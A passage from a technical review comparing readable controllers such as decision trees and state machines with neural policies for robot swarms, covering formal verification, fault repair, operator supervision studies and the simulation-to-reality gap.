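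This is good evidence about the networks in this grid world, but most of it comes from the simulation. At a rate of 0.2%, 10,000 episodes contain about 20 collisions, which is enough to conclude that the rate is well below 1% without any tree or model checker. PRISM, by contrast, covers every path through its model, including those too rare to turn up in a simulation. An engineer can also change the starting positions in the model and rerun the check with the same trees. This matters because the published figures apply only to drones that start at random positions across the grid, and may not hold for a team that takes off from one corner.

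### What adding up pairs can miss

The number of pairs grows faster than the number of drones. Ten drones form 45 pairs, and at about 0.03% per pair the sum is 1.35%. The paper describes this as approaching the 1% limit, but it exceeds the limit. At the same rate, even nine drones would exceed it, with 36 pairs and a sum of 1.08%. The real collision probability could still be below 1%, since the sum is only an upper bound, but the method could no longer confirm it. Farooq and Iqbal suggest checking clusters of nearby drones jointly, which would leave fewer terms to add.

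The stand-ins are another source of error. Farooq and Iqbal put this error at no more than 0.08 percentage points per pair, or 1.68 points for the 21 pairs in a team of seven. That alone exceeds the 1% limit, and adding the 0.41% they computed for seven drones brings the total to 2.09%, although they write that the total would stay well below the limit even in this worst case. By the same calculation, five drones would also exceed the limit, with 0.3% plus ten times 0.08 points, or 1.1%.

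The figure of 0.08 is doubtful. It is how much the whole team's collision probability changed when Farooq and Iqbal halved the data for the stand-ins. Applying it to every pair probably overstates the error, since the riskiest pair in a team of seven had a collision probability of only 0.042%. But one such change is not an upper limit on the error, so the worst case remains unknown.

Farooq and Iqbal propose addressing this problem with an interval model, which replaces each single estimate, such as a 20% chance that a stand-in moves left, with a range, such as 18% to 22%. PRISM then computes the highest collision probability possible within these ranges. Farooq and Iqbal expect this to raise the five-drone result from 0.3% to about 0.8% and to take two to three times as long, but they leave adding it to their method for future work. If the seven-drone result rose by the same factor, it would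 reach about 1.1%. Interval models also address only the uncertainty in the estimated probabilities and would not prove that the networks behave like the trees.

Even an exact sum covers only failures that involve two robots at a time, such as a collision between two drones in the same cell. It misses the blocked nest, because two carrying robots alone never trigger SPREAD OUT. Stand-ins could supply the missing neighbours, but they move as robots did in earlier episodes. If the nest never jammed in those episodes, the model might not contain a jam either. Farooq and Iqbal partly allow for this by checking the cooperation requirements on all drones within radio range of one another, but they acknowledge that the model may miss effects that spread over more than two radio links.

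### What a person can still check

The trees that PRISM checked have about 1,800 tests each, too many to read in full. Farooq and Iqbal propose giving auditors subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes, found by tracing the paths to leaves where collisions are likely. An auditor can follow such a subtree and judge whether it makes sense for a drone that is close to another. But no one can confirm the 0.3% from the subtree alone, because it applies to the full trees, the stand-ins and the random starts together. The auditor also has to trust that the extraction found every leaf that matters. The paper does not report any trials with readers.

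People can contribute more by reading the requirements, because each is only a line long and PRISM checks exactly what is written. The model counts a collision when two drones are in the same cell at the same time. Two neighbouring drones that swap cells in one step never share a cell, although real drones might collide halfway. If the model permits such swaps, the 0.3% figure does not include them.

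The published results for two requirements also conflict. The paper reports that the drones met the requirement to capture at least three targets in 70% of episodes. It also reports that they failed the requirement to capture all targets within 200 steps in 50% of episodes, reaching only 43.8%. There are only three targets and every episode has 200 steps, so as written, both requirements describe the same event. The two results cannot both be right unless the model counts captures in a way the definitions leave out.

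The size of the model is also worth checking. The paper gives about 160,000 reachable states for a pair of drones, but the drones' positions on the grid alone allow 400 × 400, or 160,000, combinations. That leaves hardly any room for the messages and captured targets that the model is also supposed to track, and the paper does not explain why the two numbers match. None of these checks requires reading a tree, and all of them affect how far an engineer or operator can rely on the result.

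### Flying the trees instead of the networks

If engineers replaced the networks with the trees, PRISM would have checked the same controller that flies, and the guarantee would no longer depend on how closely the trees match the networks. The model could also omit the random actions at the leaves, since a tree always chooses the same action in the same situation. Without them, the collision probability falls from 0.3% to 0.25%.

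A team controlled by the trees would be somewhat less capable than one controlled by the networks. The trees capture all targets in 43.8% of episodes, compared with 48.2% for the networks, and they coordinate fewer captures. The comparison is rough because the trees' results come from a model and the networks' results from a simulation. The paper reports no simulation in which the trees control the whole team, so their actual performance is unknown.

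The trees also cannot fully replace the networks, because they choose only movements, while the networks also compose the messages. Engineers would have to keep the message-composing part of each network or distil it separately. They would also have to re-estimate the stand-ins from episodes flown by the trees. Even then, the guarantee would apply to a grid where every move succeeds, whereas real drones drift, brake and lose radio contact.

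Directly training or searching for a tree avoids the transfer problem because there is no network to copy. The guarantee from Demirović and colleagues covers only the chosen starting states, but they point to methods that can verify a finished tree for infinitely many starting states if the engineer has an explicit model of the system.

### Verifying the networks directly

Another way to avoid the transfer problem is to verify the neural policies themselves. The most mature tools check one decision at a time. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has an obstacle straight ahead and must not choose "forward" for any reading within the range of its sensor noise. Some tools search for a reading that breaks this rule. The problem is NP-hard, and the worst-case running time grows exponentially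 with the size of the network. Other tools compute a range that is certain to contain all the network's possible outputs. If the range is too wide to settle the question, they divide the readings into smaller groups and check each group.

A decision tree makes single decisions much easier to check. The carrying tree has only one DROP leaf, which a robot reaches only when the answers to "carrying?" and "floor white?" are both yes. A reader can confirm in seconds that no robot will select DROP while its sensor reads the floor as grey or black. A computer can check the 1,801 leaves of a drone's tree the same way.

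The tree loses much of this advantage when the question concerns a whole mission, because most of the difficulty then comes from the world around the robot. Marzari and colleagues explain that such checks need a model of how the world responds to each action. Methods that track every place a robot might reach also become less precise with each step, because they must allow for more possibilities. A small grid world like Farooq and Iqbal's keeps the problem manageable, but the trees may then be unnecessary. Some tools run a neural policy on each state of a finite model and record its action, which produces an exact model without first copying the policy into a tree. Farooq and Iqbal cite two of these tools, which they say are limited to single agents and cannot handle communication between robots.

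Marzari and colleagues name multi-agent systems as an open challenge for direct verification. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) take a first step towards it, for networks with internal memory. Checking such a network means considering what the robot might remember. Their method learns to recognise memory contents that could have arisen in a given situation, samples from them, and estimates how many lead to an undesired action, with a stated margin of error and level of confidence. An exact answer would require measuring the whole set of memory contents that lead to the undesired action, and they prove that this is computationally infeasible in general.

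Marzari and Marchesini check each robot in a team separately and report the result for the worst one. This keeps the work manageable but can understate the risk to the team. If each of five robots independently has a 1% chance of taking an undesired action, the chance that at least one does is 4.9%, but the reported figure is 1%. They also count a team as free of violations when every robot meets its own requirement. The robots in the blocked nest could pass such a check because none of them breaks its own rule.

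## Repairing and supervising the robots

An engineer who finds the carrying team's nest blocked, as in the alcove example, can trace the jam back to a line of the controller. The repair takes five steps:

1. Make every robot log its readings, its answers to the tests, the action it chose, the time and the version of its controller. A state machine must also log its active state.
2. Start at the moment when the failure became visible and work backwards to the first action that was wrong for the task.
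3. Check whether the readings at that step were correct. If they were, the fault is in the rule or in the module that carried out the action.
4. Edit the rule or the module.
5. Test the whole team again, both from the starting positions that led to the failure and from others.

With 20 robots each choosing ten actions a second, a ten-minute run produces 120,000 log entries. Most of them repeat the entry before, so a robot can save space by storing a new line only when something changes. For one robot in the alcove, the log might contain these lines:

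| Time | Carrying | Floor | Neighbours | Answers | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:08 | yes | grey | 3 | yes, no | GO TO NEST |
| 4:10 | yes | white | 4 | yes, yes | DROP |
| 4:11 | no | white | 4 | no, no, yes | SPREAD OUT |
| 4:19 | no | white | 6 | no, no, yes | SPREAD OUT |

The first wrong action is at 4:11. The readings are correct, but the robot moves away from the crowd at the entrance when it should be leaving the nest. The engineer could add a test above the crowding test, so that an unloaded robot on white floor always chooses SEARCH. A single robot would then leave without trouble. With 20 robots the nest could still jam, because loaded robots fill the only entrance and nothing in their half of the tree makes them give way. None of their logs contains an action that looks wrong, so the engineer would probably discover this fault only by testing the whole team.

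For a neural policy, the first two steps are the same, but the network has no line that the engineer can correct. The engineer can add training runs that start in a crowded nest, or change the reward, for instance by deducting points for every unloaded robot that stays there. Both remedies change weights that the network also uses elsewhere, so the robots may start to behave differently at the depot. A third option is to add a separate safety rule that overrides the network in the nest and leaves its weights alone. Retraining has an advantage, because the engineer only has to recognise that the jam is bad, whereas to edit a rule, the engineer must know a better one. After any of these changes, the engineer has to test the whole team of robots again.

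Many repairs leave the structure of the state machine unchanged. *Can Large Language Models Help Developers with Robotic Finite State Machine Modification?* (Gan, Song and colleagues, 2024) reviews 87 changes from the code history of a team that builds household robots for the RoboCup@Home competition. Only six altered the structure of a state machine. The others made changes such as renaming a state or modifying what happens inside one.

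Gan and colleagues then asked two language models from 2024 to make the six structural changes. Both models reproduced five of them exactly. In the sixth, both invented the name of a condition, which they corrected once they were given the code for the relevant state. GPT-4o averaged about a minute per change, while a person averaged almost three. But the instructions listed the states and switches to add or remove, so the experiment did not test whether the models could find a fault or work out how to repair it.

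### Four numbers in an evolved tree

In *Onboard Evolution of Understandable Swarm Behaviors*, Jones, Winfield and colleagues (2019) analysed and improved a behaviour tree that a swarm had evolved on its own processors. Nine e-puck robots with added computing power shared a small arena with a blue frisbee, which they had to push towards one end. Whenever the frisbee touched either end wall, the researchers put it back in the centre. The score was the frisbee's average speed in the right direction, as a share of a robot's top speed, and pushing it the wrong way lowered the score.

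Each robot evolved 256 trees by simulating the whole swarm, and received good trees from the other robots. Every two minutes it switched to the best tree it had. A run lasted 16 minutes, so the robots loaded their last tree after 14. Over 20 runs, the evolved trees reached an average score of 0.21 in simulation, but the real robots averaged 0.085 in the last two minutes. Jones and colleagues tested each run separately and attributed the difference to sampling error in 18 of them. However, the real score was lower in 19 of the 20 runs, which suggests a reality gap.

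For their analysis they chose a tree that had spread to seven of the nine robots in one run. It had 134 nodes. Software removed the dead branches, and nine nodes remained. To check the result, the researchers simulated nine robots with each version for 60 seconds and compared every position, sensor reading and motor command. With invented names for the two behaviours, the short tree works like this:

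```
Fallback
├─ avoid collisions
├─ Sequence: frisbee straight ahead?, PUSH
└─ LOOK FOR FRISBEE
```

In LOOK FOR FRISBEE, a robot drives in an anticlockwise curve until the frisbee comes into view and then steers towards it. PUSH depends mainly on the compass. A robot drives forward if it faces the target end and stops if it faces the other way, so only robots behind the frisbee push it.

A single robot using this tree pushes the frisbee poorly. It slowly turns off course, loses the frisbee from the centre of its view, turns back too little and may end up pushing the frisbee in a circle. Two robots correct each other. When the frisbee drifts to one side, one of them spends more time steering towards it, and collision avoidance keeps the two apart. None of the tree's nine nodes is an explicit rule for cooperation. The researchers explained how the robots cooperate with plots of simulated paths,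 coloured by the behaviour active at each moment.

Based on this analysis, they set out to make a single robot push reliably. They changed four numbers by hand and compared the versions in simulation. They based the group score on 1,000 runs with different starting positions.

| | Evolved tree | Edited tree |
|---|---|---|
| PUSH: weight on driving forward | 20.7 | 48 |
| PUSH: weight on turning | 6.55 | 2 |
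| LOOK FOR FRISBEE: angle of the curve | 39° | 70.3° |
| LOOK FOR FRISBEE: pull towards the frisbee | 12.3 | 48 |
| Score of one robot alone | 0.039 | 0.12 |
| Score of the group | 0.27 | 0.30 |

The weight on turning fell from about 1/3 to 1/24 of the weight on driving forward, so a pushing robot now turns off course more slowly. A single robot's score tripled, but the group's rose only about 10%, because its members had already been making up for one another's weakness and there is only one frisbee to push. In tests of the original tree with up to 16 robots, the score levelled off at around 0.3.

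The readers in this study had designed the robots' behaviours, the simulator and the evolutionary method. An outsider would have had to learn all of this first, and might not pass even the simpler reading tests described earlier. The researchers also improved a good controller instead of repairing a broken one. They report only simulation scores for the edited tree, and did not compare their hand-tuning with an optimiser that adjusts the same four numbers. The study does show that people can work out a useful edit from an evolved tree of 134 nodes.

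They did this work after the run. During a run, each robot replaces its tree every two minutes, so an edit would soon disappear unless it also entered the evolving population.

### When a faster robot slows the team

In the frisbee task, the edit helped both the single robot and the group. An invented example shows how helping one can hurt the other. Suppose 20 robots carrying items can take either of two routes from the depot to the nest. The long route always takes 60 seconds. The short one goes through a narrow corridor, and each trip takes three seconds multiplied by the number of robots using it. The controller sends odd-numbered robots through the corridor and even-numbered ones the long way. Ten robots then need 30 seconds and ten need 60, an average of 45.

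An engineer notices in the logs that robot 2 takes twice as long as robot 1, and deletes the test "even number?", which kept robot 2 out of the corridor. With the edit on robot 2 alone, eleven robots use the corridor and robot 2's trip drops from 60 seconds to 33. Once all the robots have the new version, 20 of them use the corridor and every trip takes 60 seconds. The average trip is then a third longer than before the edit, and no robot is faster.

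The deleted line was easy to read, but it seemed to send the robot on a pointless detour because the benefit went to other robots. Its value depends on the size of the team. With six robots, all of them could use the corridor and arrive in 18 seconds, so deleting the line would be right. The engineer therefore has to retest the edited controller with as many robots as the mission will use, and with fewer in case some break down.

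### What operators ask about

An engineer can stop the robots and study their logs, but an operator in a live mission rarely has time to read a controller. In an 11-minute simulated mission with 40 robots (described later in this section), the interface recorded 140 operator actions, about one every five seconds.

In *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)*, Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn used a questionnaire to find out what a swarm should be able to explain. They asked 26 swarm experts to consider two failures of a drone swarm searching for survivors after a hurricane. The swarm suddenly stopped on its way in one case and missed some of the casualties in the other. The experts suggested explanations and listed questions they would ask to find the cause. The table shows how often each topic came up.

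| Topic | Example of a question | In explanations | In questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | What share of the robots agree? | 24 | 18 |
| Path planning | Is the route free of collisions? | 22 | 14 |
| Communication | Are the robots synchronised? | 19 | 6 |
| Hardware | What are the limits of the sensors? | 16 | 5 |
| Scheduling | Why does this group have this task? | 14 | 8 |
| Architecture and design | How did someone choose the swarm's size? | 5 | 6 |

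Questions about the robots' fixed rules fall mostly in the last row, which accounts for 5 of 100 explanations and 6 of 57 questions. Most of the other topics require live data from the robots. The counts come from a small group of specialists, many of them researchers, who answered without time pressure, so operators might ask about other things. Even so, the results suggest that showing operators the controller would answer few of their questions.

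### Explaining one robot or the swarm

With a readable controller, explaining what a single robot is doing takes almost no extra work. For example, robot 7 might be moving away from the nest entrance because it is carrying nothing, the floor isn't black and it has five neighbours. With 20 robots, an operator would get 20 such explanations, all correct, and still might not realise that the nest is blocked.

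An explanation of the swarm has to combine information from individual robots, for example by reporting that "14 of 20 robots are in SPREAD OUT, and 12 of those are in the nest". Software can count the robots this way because the actions have names. A neural policy that chooses among named actions allows the same count, but one that sets wheel speeds directly doesn't. The count alone doesn't explain why the robots fail to leave the nest.

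The experts in the xSwarm study warned that reading an explanation can delay an operator's reaction in an emergency. They also expected irrelevant information to grow quickly with the number of robots, and poor communication to leave some explanations out of date. If three robots lost contact a minute ago, a count such as "14 of 20" may be wrong, so a display should show how old its data is.

Summaries also cannot replace access to individual robots. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* that operators often still need this access to diagnose faults. A broken floor sensor on one robot hardly changes a count taken across 20 robots, but that robot's own log may make the fault obvious.

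### A forecast during the mission

Operators can also use predictions of what the swarm will achieve. Abioye, Hunt and colleagues tested this in *A User Study Evaluation of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime*, with 180 people supervising simulated delivery drones. The drones had to deliver 40 parcels within six minutes on a budget of £2,000. Participants could only add or remove drones, keeping between three and ten in the air. More drones delivered faster but cost more.

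In some missions, the display showed a forecast of the time by which the mission had a 99% chance of being complete, and how adding or removing one drone would change that time. A model checker produced the forecast by repeatedly simulating a formal model of the drones, starting from their current positions and battery levels. Three experiments with 60 people each compared the forecast, a fake forecast and no forecast, two at a time. The table gives the results of the two experiments that included missions without a forecast.

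| | Finished in time | Also spent £1,800–2,200 |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 29 of 60 | 19 |
| Real forecast | 46 of 60 | 35 |
| No forecast | 25 of 60 | 19 |
| Fake forecast | 46 of 60 | 25 |

The real forecast did not measurably increase workload, which participants rated at 4.77 with it and 4.74 without it. But the fake forecast, which added a random 200 to 400 seconds to the current time, helped as many people finish as the real one. This may be because every fake forecast from 160 seconds into the mission was later than the six-minute deadline, which prompted people to add drones whether or not they needed them. The real forecast seems to have helped mainly with the budget, as 35 people who had it finished close to the budget, compared with 25 who had the fake one. These were different groups, so the comparison is only approximate.

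Finishing more missions is therefore weak evidence that operators understand a swarm better. The forecast also requires a model of how the drones behave. A short explicit rule makes this modeling easier, but repeated simulation works with a neural policy too, so the controller doesn't have to be readable.

### Approving plans and marking no-go areas

The 11-minute mission comes from *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Operators in the paper's system approve plans instead of reading controllers. Engineers write the mission's rules, such as rescuing casualties before fighting large fires, in temporal logic, a formal notation for the order of events. Software turns these rules into a state machine of permitted task orders. A language model proposes short sequences of subtasks within those limits, and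 the operator can accept or change them.

In a study with 18 volunteers, three of them experts, the average number of interventions fell from 3.49 with manual planning to 0.79 with the system. Non-experts' planning time also fell, from 101 seconds to 48. The effect on workload is unclear because the paper reports reductions of both 11.5% and 49%.

When Chen and colleagues removed human checking in simulation, the quality score of the plans fell from 9.8 to 5.9 and the number of finished tasks from 97.6 to 57.4. The quality score measures agreement with experts' plans, so human corrections would be expected to raise it, but the number of finished tasks is independent evidence that checking helped. Checking also lengthened planning from 2.5 to 15.2 seconds. The system assumes that a robot can carry out each action in an approved plan, but approval doesn't guarantee this.

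*Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 31 participants guided 20 simulated robots to a target past hazards that the robots could not detect. On a tablet, participants marked dangerous cells, which the robots then treated as obstacles, and swiped to push nearby robots in one direction. At least one robot ended within 12 metres of the target in 98% of tasks, but all the working robots did so in only 19%. Participants lost the most robots to moving hazards, typically seven of 20. The study shows that people can steer a swarm by setting limits, without knowing the rules the robots follow, but it doesn't show how much the tablet design helped because it had no second interface for comparison.

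An operator's workload also depends on how many drones they were watching just before. Across two studies, Hunt and colleagues showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload. When the number of drones fell by two from one clip to the next, they tended to report at least as much workload as when it stayed the same. Jumps of eight or more removed this carry-over, but large increases lowered accuracy. The effects were small, and the task involved only watching. If the effects hold in real missions, withdrawing two faulty drones may not immediately reduce an operator's workload.

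### Which kinds of control depend on readability

A readable controller supports some forms of human control more than others, and each form has other requirements.

| Form of control | What a readable controller adds | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Approving | a person can check the rules before the robots use them | enough time, and a safe way for the robots to wait |
| Editing | a person can find and change the line responsible | tests with the whole team, and a way to update every robot |
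| Setting limits | a person can check that no branch ignores the limit | robots that know their position and receive new limits |
| Assigning fault | an investigator can compare each action with the rule | complete logs with matching clocks |
| Stopping | a person can check that the stop rule has priority | a working radio link, or a stop rule on the robot itself |

Approving and editing mostly happen before a mission or during a pause, like the one in which Nazzari and colleagues' operator requested new gestures.

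A robot's log can help investigators assign fault. Suppose a robot drops an item on grey floor. If its log recorded "white", the sensor is the likely cause. If it recorded "grey", the robot did not execute the printed tree, which never allows DROP on grey floor. When the readings are correct and the robot follows the tree but the result is still bad, the fault is in the rule. With a neural policy, an investigator can also detect a faulty sensor, but a bad action after correct readings can be traced only to the network as a whole. In the blocked nest, investigators would have to combine the logs of several robots. These checks identify the technical cause, but who is responsible for it is a separate question.

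Of the ways to supervise robots, a stop command depends least on having a readable controller. In Abioye and colleagues' simulator, the button for removing a drone removes whichever one next reaches the hub. This is adequate for controlling costs, but as an emergency stop it would not work on a drone that never returns. A radio command has a similar weakness because it cannot reach a robot that has lost contact.

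Engineers can add a rule to the robot itself, such as a branch at the top of its behaviour tree that stops it after five seconds without contact. A reader can confirm that this branch comes before all others, but only a trial can show whether the robot detects the lost contact and whether its brakes work. A drone needs a different action, such as landing, because it cannot simply switch off its motors in the air.

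## Comparing with neural policies on real robots and under change

Published comparisons between readable controllers and neural policies have conflicting results, partly because researchers set them up differently. A fair comparison meets six conditions, and leaving out any one can change the result.

1. Both controllers get the same sensor readings. In Kannapiran and colleagues' swarm-separation task, the network had more detailed readings than the handwritten state machine, which may explain its lead.
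2. Both design methods get the same number of simulated runs. Maple's behaviour trees foraged better than Chocolate's state machines with a small budget and worse with a large one.
3. Each method produces several independent designs. If method A produces the better controller in 70% of pairings with method B, a test with one design from each picks the wrong method 30% of the time. With ten pairs, B wins the majority only about 5% of the time, and another 10% of tests end in a tie. Running a single design ten times doesn't help, because it shows how lucky the runs were and not how lucky the search was.
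4. A trivial controller takes the same test. Without that comparison, a result close to chance, such as Ligot and colleagues' 13 of 20 robots on one spot, can look like coordination.
5. The final test uses real robots. A ranking from simulation can disappear or reverse on hardware.
6. The researchers check whether the ranking depends on the scoring rules. Díez and Aznar did this for two neural policies in *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design*. When robots could drive on after a collision, one policy explored more of a corridor than the other (20.4 sectors against 19.4). When a collision stopped a robot for good, it explored less (11.5 against 13.6).

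### Nine neural methods on real robots

The most thorough comparison of this kind is *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* (Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues, 2021). It compares Chocolate, which assembles state machines from ready-made behaviours, with nine ways of evolving neural policies. The trivial baseline is a random walk that works like Chocolate's Exploration module.

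Twenty e-pucks had to carry out five missions in an arena of about five square metres:

| Mission | Task | Score | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | gather on one of two black areas | robots on the fuller area, added up over all steps | 180 s |
| Homing | gather on a single black area | robots on it at the end | 120 s |
| Foraging | travel between black food sources and a white nest | round trips | 180 s |
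| Shelter | gather in a white area with walls on three sides | robots inside, added up over all steps | 180 s |
| Directional gate | drive through a gate from north to south | passages in the right direction minus those in the wrong one | 120 s |

Each method produced ten controllers for each mission, for a total of 450 neural policies and 50 state machines. Every design had a budget of 200,000 simulated runs in the same simulator. The simulator added noise and varied the starting conditions, two standard precautions against the reality gap. Nobody adjusted a method by hand for a particular mission. The team then loaded the controllers onto the robots unchanged, ran the trials in random order and discarded none. A camera above the arena tracked the robots so that a computer could calculate the scores.

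The networks were small, with 50 weights in the simplest and 353 in those with a layer of intermediate units. Each received 24 sensor values and one constant, and set the speeds of the two wheels. One of the nine methods, EvoStick, uses a very basic form of evolution that keeps the best 20 of 100 networks and fills the other 80 places with mutated copies. The other eight search in more sophisticated ways, and four of these also evolve the wiring.

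In simulation, the neural policies did about as well as Chocolate's state machines and sometimes better. All the methods clearly beat the random walk. On the real robots, every neural method did significantly worse than Chocolate and only slightly better than the random walk. Chocolate lost some performance too, but much less. The few differences between the neural methods also disappeared there, so the more sophisticated ones had no practical advantage over EvoStick.

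Videos and plots of the robots' paths suggest why. The real robots tended to cluster, mostly against the walls. Real robots get stuck more easily than simulated ones, which slip past walls and one another. Some of the real robots also followed squashed, irregular paths instead of the orderly circles seen in simulation. Hasselmann and colleagues attribute this to small differences between individual robots.

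Such differences can have a large effect. Suppose a network makes a robot circle by setting its wheels, which are 5 cm apart, to 10 and 9 cm per second. The radius is half the distance between the wheels, multiplied by the sum of the speeds and divided by their difference, which gives 47.5 cm. If the faster wheel runs 5% too slowly, the radius grows to 92.5 cm. The same fault would also make a robot drift while it explores at random, but exploration doesn't depend on an exact path.

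The random walk scored about the same in simulation as in reality. Hasselmann and colleagues conclude that the simulator was reasonably accurate and that the networks had overfitted to it, meaning that evolution had adapted them to details of the simulator that don't exist in the real world. But the random walk only partly tests the simulator, because a robot that turns away from every obstacle spends little time pressed against a wall, where the simulated friction was wrong.

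The missions also suited Chocolate, because its modules respond to floor colours, a light and neighbours, which were the main cues in all five tasks. Mauro Birattari, one of the authors, had helped develop the family of methods that includes Chocolate. Another laboratory should therefore replicate the result with other missions. But these points don't fully account for the result, because the networks received the same information and did well with it in simulation.

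### Whether newer training transfers better

The 2021 study covers small evolved networks. It doesn't cover policies trained with reinforcement learning, some of which have worked on real robots. Díez and Aznar cite an experiment from the same year in which Batra and colleagues trained drones in realistic simulations to fly in formation and avoid collisions. The learned behaviour carried over to several small real drones with limited computing power, so neural policies can cross the reality gap. The experiment doesn't show whether a readable controller would have flown better or worse.

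Hasselmann and colleagues recommend regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training conditions too closely. One technique is to stop the evolution early. Another is to penalise large weights. Díez and Aznar tried this on a policy evolved with CMA-ES, one of the algorithms in the 2021 study, by subtracting from its score a penalty that grew with the squares of its weights. A moderate penalty worked best, with 19.4 sectors explored on average, against 17.8 for a weaker penalty and 16.9 for a stronger one.

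The penalty did not make this policy robust to bad sensor data. When Díez and Aznar added 15% noise to the camera images, the policy explored only 9.8 sectors. Another policy, evolved with a different algorithm and no such penalty, dropped from 20.4 sectors to 20.0. The two algorithms differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that the penalty did harm.

All of these tests were in simulation, and Díez and Aznar say their immediate priority is to run trials on real robots. They also cite the 2021 study as support for choosing CMA-ES. In that study, CMA-ES was competitive with the other neural methods, but on real robots all of them were only slightly better than a random walk.

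### Restriction or readability

Readability cannot by itself narrow the reality gap, because a robot moves the same way whether or not anyone can read its controller. Hasselmann and colleagues credit Chocolate's restricted design space, the limited set of behaviours its optimiser can produce, with narrowing the gap. Chocolate's state machines are both restricted and readable, so finding out which property matters requires testing controllers that have only one of them.

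Hand-written code is readable, at least to whoever wrote it, but it can produce almost any behaviour. *An Experiment in Automatic Design of Robot Swarms* (Francesca et al., 2014) compared the five doctoral students with Vanilla and EvoStick. The students' controllers also suffered from the reality gap, and limiting the design to existing modules helped both the people and the automatic methods. The evidence from five people is thin, but it suggests that readability alone offers little protection against the reality gap.

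Jones and colleagues' frisbee-pushing behaviour trees also scored lower on real robots than in simulation, although the one that the researchers analysed was readable after pruning.

The opposite case is a restricted controller that people can't fully read. In *AutoMoDe-Arlequin*, Ligot, Hasselmann and Birattari (2020) evolved a set of neural networks once, without a particular mission in mind, with each network producing one behaviour. An optimiser then assembled the networks into state machines, just as Chocolate assembles handwritten modules. A reader can see when a robot switches behaviours, but not how the active network steers. Ligot and colleagues compared these machines with Chocolate and EvoStick on real robots and described the preliminary results as promising.

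| Controller | Can a person read it? | Limited to ready-made behaviours? | On real robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate's state machines | yes | yes | small loss |
| Unrestricted code by students | yes, at least its author | no | larger loss than with modules |
| Evolved networks | no | no | little better than a random walk |
| Arlequin's state machines | only the switches | yes, to evolved networks | promising |

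A third possible explanation is that the people who wrote Chocolate's modules knew how real e-pucks behave. Arlequin also helps test this, because its modules come from evolution, so good results on real robots would have to come mostly from the restricted assembly. A stronger test would let a neural network switch between Chocolate's six handwritten behaviours, using the same readings and simulation budget as Chocolate. If the network transferred as well as Chocolate, engineers could rule out readable switching rules as the cause.

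Chocolate's controllers are more restricted than EvoStick's, even though they can involve more choices. A full Chocolate machine has four behaviours with at most one setting each, and 16 switches that each need a condition, a destination and up to two settings. That makes as many as 72 choices, compared with 50 weights in EvoStick's network. Each of those weights can affect the wheel speeds directly, whereas most of Chocolate's choices only determine when the robot changes from one tested way of driving to another.

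A readable format therefore doesn't guarantee that a controller will transfer well to real robots. A decision tree that sets wheel speeds from raw sensor values could overfit to a simulator just as a network does, while a neural policy that chooses among a few reliable behaviours might transfer well.

### Images, fine control and large teams

Readable rules suit the e-pucks' 24 sensor values, each of which has a clear meaning, but they do not suit camera images. Even a small colour image of 64 × 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers. A test such as "is this pixel's red value above 90?" does not identify walls or robots, and its result changes with the lighting.

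Díez and Aznar trained simulated robots to wander through a corridor using only such images. One network, trained on about 45,000 simulated images, compresses each image into 32 numbers. A second network, with 3,704 weights, uses these numbers to choose between driving forward, turning left, turning right and stopping. The robots all run the same policy and can't communicate. Training used four robots in one corridor, which the researchers divided into 22 sectors to measure exploration.

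They compared the result with a handwritten rule that steers away from nearby obstacles. The rule is simple, but it used a laser scanner, which measures distances precisely. The table shows the average number of sectors the robots visited in 100 runs of about 28 minutes each.

| Test | Sectors in total | Handwritten rule with laser | Best neural policy with camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training corridor, four robots | 22 | 20.9 | 20.4 |
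| The same with 15% sensor noise | 22 | 19.6 | 20.0 |
| New corridor with a corner | 26 | 24.8 | 21.5 |
| New corridor with an intersection | 30 | 20.4 | 21.6 |
| New corridor with a narrow passage | 33 | 31.2 | 22.5 |
| Narrow passage, 16 robots | 33 | 33.0 | 27.8 |

The handwritten rule was significantly better in the corridors with a corner and a narrow passage. In the first, second and fourth rows, the difference could be due to chance. In the training corridor, robots running the neural policy were in contact with one another 2.7% of the time, compared with 4.7% for the rule. They also used about 31% less energy, mainly because a camera needs much less power than a laser scanner. This figure leaves out the energy for running the networks, which could reduce or cancel the saving.

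The study therefore shows that a small neural policy can work with a cheap camera. It doesn't show whether a readable controller could too, because none received the camera images, and the handwritten rule used a better sensor. For a fair test, a network could turn each image into a few named quantities, such as the distance to the nearest wall and whether a robot is ahead, and a decision tree could use them to choose the action. The network would still be unreadable, but engineers could tell from a robot's log whether the network had misjudged the scene or the tree had chosen badly.

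Readable controllers have had mixed results in fine continuous control. Ringer and Tokic's tree for a running robot performed far worse than its teacher, while Paleja and colleagues' trees, which have formulas in their leaves, mostly performed nearly as well as the best network. Both results come from single agents in simulation.

The evidence on coordination is also mixed. In *Cognition to Control*, the neural policy modestly outperformed the decision tree with three carriers, while HYDRAVIPER's trees slightly outperformed their teachers with seven traffic lights. Neither team is large, and the published results do not show at what size, if any, readable controllers perform worse than neural policies.

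The form of the inputs may matter more than the number of robots. Díez and Aznar describe a 2025 system by Bezerra and colleagues for dividing tasks among robots. Each robot feeds a grid map of its surroundings into a neural network designed for image-like data. A decision tree would have the same difficulty with this map as with camera images. A robot that only needs to count its neighbours can use the same rule in a team of 20 or 200, although the threshold may need to change.

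A controller can also combine learning with an explicit rule. According to Díez and Aznar, Liu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to adjust artificial potential fields, a classical method in which a robot moves as if its goal attracted it and obstacles repelled it. The learned part sets the parameters of the movement formula, which stays readable.

### Three kinds of change

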